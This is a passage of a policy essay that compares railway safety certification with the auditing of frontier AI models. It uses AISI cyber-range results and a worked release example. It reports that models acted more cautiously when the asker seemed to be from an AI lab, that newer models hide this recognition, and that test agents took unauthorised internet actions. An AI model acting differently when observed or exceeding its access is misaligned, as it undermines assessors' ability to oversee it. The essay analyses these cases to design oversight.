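| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but not Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment |
| May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Solved Zero Energy, the hardest range, in all 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs |

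The May results come from a follow-up by AISI, and the December ones from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

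The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

A range that a model solves every time cannot show how much better the next model is. AISI had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon no longer distinguish the strongest models from each other. It also measures the length of the hacking tasks, in expert working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded the projection. The length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the first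 rate and almost six times at the second. A test that suits one yearly audit could therefore be far too easy by the next.

Assessors also have little time to test a model before its release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. In an early post, AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days but the deepest assessments, with human experts, take several weeks.

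Rail's detailed technical rules take years to write and amend, so they work less well at this speed, and certificates with no end date are unsuitable. But a NoBo's practice of starting at the design stage and issuing intermediate statements becomes more useful, because it leaves less to do at the end. Brundage and colleagues would divide the work by how fast things change. Auditors would periodically examine a company's management and safety culture in depth, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily.

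### Few leaders, with others close behind

Rail law covers many applicants across the EU, so private assessors do the detailed work and the authority mostly checks the file. Frontier AI has so few leading developers that a government could examine each one more closely. Placing ten full-time inspectors at each of six companies would take only 60 people. Having so few developers also weakens the case for letting each one choose its assessor.

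But open models, whose files anyone can download, trail closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A rule that covered only today's leading developers would soon miss other developers' models with the same abilities.

The rail rules on withdrawal also work less well for open models. An authority can order a train out of service, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A check before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Delaying a closed model may postpone the danger by only a few months, although that could give companies time to repair their networks.

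### Abilities that appear late

Railway engineers don't know every hazard in advance either, as the ice under the Fyra showed. But unlike a train, a model can gain new abilities when a third party publishes software. AISI's early post lists new third-party agent software as a reason to retest an unchanged model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking tests when the software around it condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of the task.

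Models may also behave differently for different people, whereas a train brakes the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. Krywko reported that the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models' answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to work for an AI lab, though the differences were small on average. Some older models revealed in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder for assessors to notice.

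A rail assessor can usually assume that a system will behave in service as it did in the test, but that is much less safe to assume for AI. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed, much like an unannounced factory visit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An assessor probably needs both these samples and tests that look for problems in advance. The rail practice of keeping a hazard log open throughout a system's life should carry over unchanged.

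### Secrets and dangerous tests

Any rail rule that has several assessors and an authority exchanging complete files carries over less well to frontier AI, because each extra assessor with deep access is another place from which someone could steal the model's file. The thief could then run the model, possibly without its safeguards, whereas someone who stole a signalling design would still have to build the equipment.

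Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, at the developer's offices, or having an AI summarise it. An auditor who relied on a summary would have to trust it, which would be a problem if the developer's own model had written it. Interviews may be more useful. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. An engineer can also explain a decision without handing over code.

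Assessors can cause security incidents too. AISI gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access so that they could download tools during a test. OpenAI reported that the agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into it. AISI had not told them exactly how they could use the internet, and named this as a possible cause. The rail rule that test runs need their own clearance should therefore apply to the assessor's tests as well as the developer's.

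### Other ways to check a developer

Private assessors may not be the best choice for every part of the work.

**Government assessors** don't need a developer's fee, and they can use secret intelligence about likely attackers. They can also choose to assess a foreign model. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model. But officials answer to ministers, who may want their country's AI companies to succeed or may want to use the model themselves. Government assessors seem best suited to testing abilities that threaten national security. They have less of an advantage in checking whether a company follows its own procedures.

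**Resident inspectors** could see training and internal use between releases, which visiting assessors would mostly miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Dario Amodei has made a similar proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies, partly to verify that the companies are slowing the growth of AI's abilities. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' findings, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question". An AI law could have the regulator employ the inspectors, as it does at nuclear plants, so that officials would see the findings before the company redacted anything. The inspectors would still need to change companies every year or two,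 before they became too friendly with the staff.

**Accident investigators** don't need an agreed standard in advance, because they start from something that went wrong. This approach may suit AI well, because a developer can store a record of everything an agent did, whereas the Cambrian investigators lacked important logs. Illinois will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at imminent risk, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). But someone still has to investigate what is reported, and METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI invited it. A permanent investigator with legal powers to collect evidence would be a clear improvement, but it could not replace assessment before release, because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

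**Financial auditors** may be a better comparison than rail assessors for the yearly audit in Illinois. They examine a whole company, test its internal controls and keep its information confidential. In the United States, a separate board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Illinois has no such body. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit reports.

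Financial audit is a poor guide to assessing model releases, however. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but no outsider holds a reliable record of what a model can do. Auditors also report on accounts after the year has ended, and don't decide whether a product is safe to sell. It would make sense to copy financial audit when assessing a developer's controls, and rail certification when assessing new models and changes to them.

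### Paperwork and small assessors

Any of these systems could turn into mere paperwork. AnsaldoBreda's quality system looked perfect on paper. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Letting assessors choose some tests themselves would help, because the developer could not then prepare only for a known list. The authority could also publish how often an assessment led a developer to change a model, delay it or restrict its use. If 50 assessments had led to no such action, either developers were very careful or the assessments were finding too little. A shared format for reports would help officials compare them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues) describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy,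 and comparable audit reports could serve the same purpose.

Strict rules could also shut out small assessors, which currently have much of the expertise. If accreditation, insurance and secure offices cost $1 million a year, an assessor that earns $50 million would spend 2% of its income on them, while one that earns $2 million would spend half. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certification with endorsements for specialities, and letting auditors work in groups or hire subcontractors. A small team that is very good at testing for deception could then work under a larger, insured firm. However, a few large firms could come to control the market, as they do in financial auditing. The authority could reduce this risk by lending secure offices to small assessors and accrediting some of them directly for narrow tasks.

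### One release, step by step

Suppose an American developer plans to release a closed model called Example-5 in June 2028. The developer is large enough to be subject to the Illinois audits and has signed the EU's code.

In January an authority draws an assessor by lot from a list of firms accredited to test models' hacking ability, and a common fund pays the fee. On a railway the applicant would choose and pay the assessor, but this example drops that rule because there are so few clients. It keeps the rail practice of appointing the assessor early. It also keeps the ban on consultancy, so the list excludes any firm that has advised the developer. A government institute tests for biological risks. The hacking assessor must also list the main risks that neither it nor the institute is examining, to avoid gaps like those around the Fyra.

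In February the developer opens a hazard log and drafts a safety case, as a railway would. It has no tolerable hazard rate to aim for, so it states that experts trying for 200 hours should be unable to get substantial help from the public product with an attack. This is a much weaker claim than a failure rate, but an assessor can test it.

In March the developer's staff want to use an early version of the model to write code inside the company. The assessor spends three days checking whether agents can get out of their test environment, then clears this use for 60 days. This follows the rail rule on test runs.

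The final model file is ready in late April. A rail NoBo is not allowed to work from a sample, but the AI assessor has to, because nobody could try every possible prompt. The assessor begins with a week of automated tests. Example-5 breaks into a standard test network in four of ten attempts, which the developer's previous model never did. That result triggers two weeks of work by human experts, who find that the safeguards miss attacks spread over several conversations.

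The assessor sends this finding to the authority the same day. A rail ISA can only advise, but this assessor can impose a short hold, which it applies only to the feature that lets customers run code. The developer improves the safeguards. In the fourth week the assessor repeats the attack with the original budget, fails to get through and closes the finding.

The developer now signs a declaration of sole responsibility, as a rail applicant does, and asks for permission to release the model. A rail authority may take four months to decide, which would be most of the time until the developer's next model, so this authority has ten working days. The permission covers the exact model file and safeguards that the assessor tested, and it expires after six months.

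Ten weeks after the release, the developer finishes an update that lets the model work alone for longer. The developer considers the change minor. A railway could decide for itself whether a change is minor, but here the assessor decides, by comparing the update with the version it examined. The updated model breaks into the test network in all ten attempts, so the network is now too easy to show how far the model has improved. The assessor borrows a harder one from the government institute and reports the new result as a minimum for the model's ability. Customers keep the old version until the assessor has finished.

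| Step | What happens to the rail rule | Does a law or code already provide for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early appointment | Adopted | Partly. The EU code tells developers to look for evaluators early. |
| Choice and payment by the applicant | Dropped | No. Developers still choose their assessors. |
| Accreditation and a ban on consultancy | Adopted, for narrow tasks | Partly. Illinois requires independence and experience but no accreditation. |
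| Hazard log and safety case | Adopted, without a hazard rate | Partly. State laws and the EU code require a framework for assessing risks. |
| Clearance for internal use | Adopted | No outside clearance. Illinois requires summaries of the risks. |
| Tests before release | Altered to allow sampling | Yes in the EU code, with exceptions. No in the state laws. |
| Findings that only the assessor can close | Adopted, with a short hold added | No |
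| Permission to release | Altered to be faster and to expire | No. Illinois requires only a disclosure statement, a fee and a report on the model. |
| Assessment of updates | Altered so that the assessor decides what matters | Partly. Illinois requires a new report for a substantially modified model. |

In Illinois, the developer itself reports on a modified model before releasing it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The separate yearly audit would continue alongside all these steps. A company that later becomes large enough to need an audit has 90 days before that duty begins, WSGR Data Advisor notes.

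The example takes six weeks from the final model file to permission. If the developer released a model every four months, that would be about a third of the time between releases. Assessors could save time by testing a nearly finished version, but such results can mislead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes two versions that were both called Claude Mythos Preview. Some early tests used the weaker one, which led people to underestimate the version that Anthropic gave to outside organisations. The assessor could do most of the expert work on a nearly finished version, then spend a week repeating the most important tests on the final file. Adding the authority's two weeks would make the wait about three weeks if the final tests revealed nothing new.
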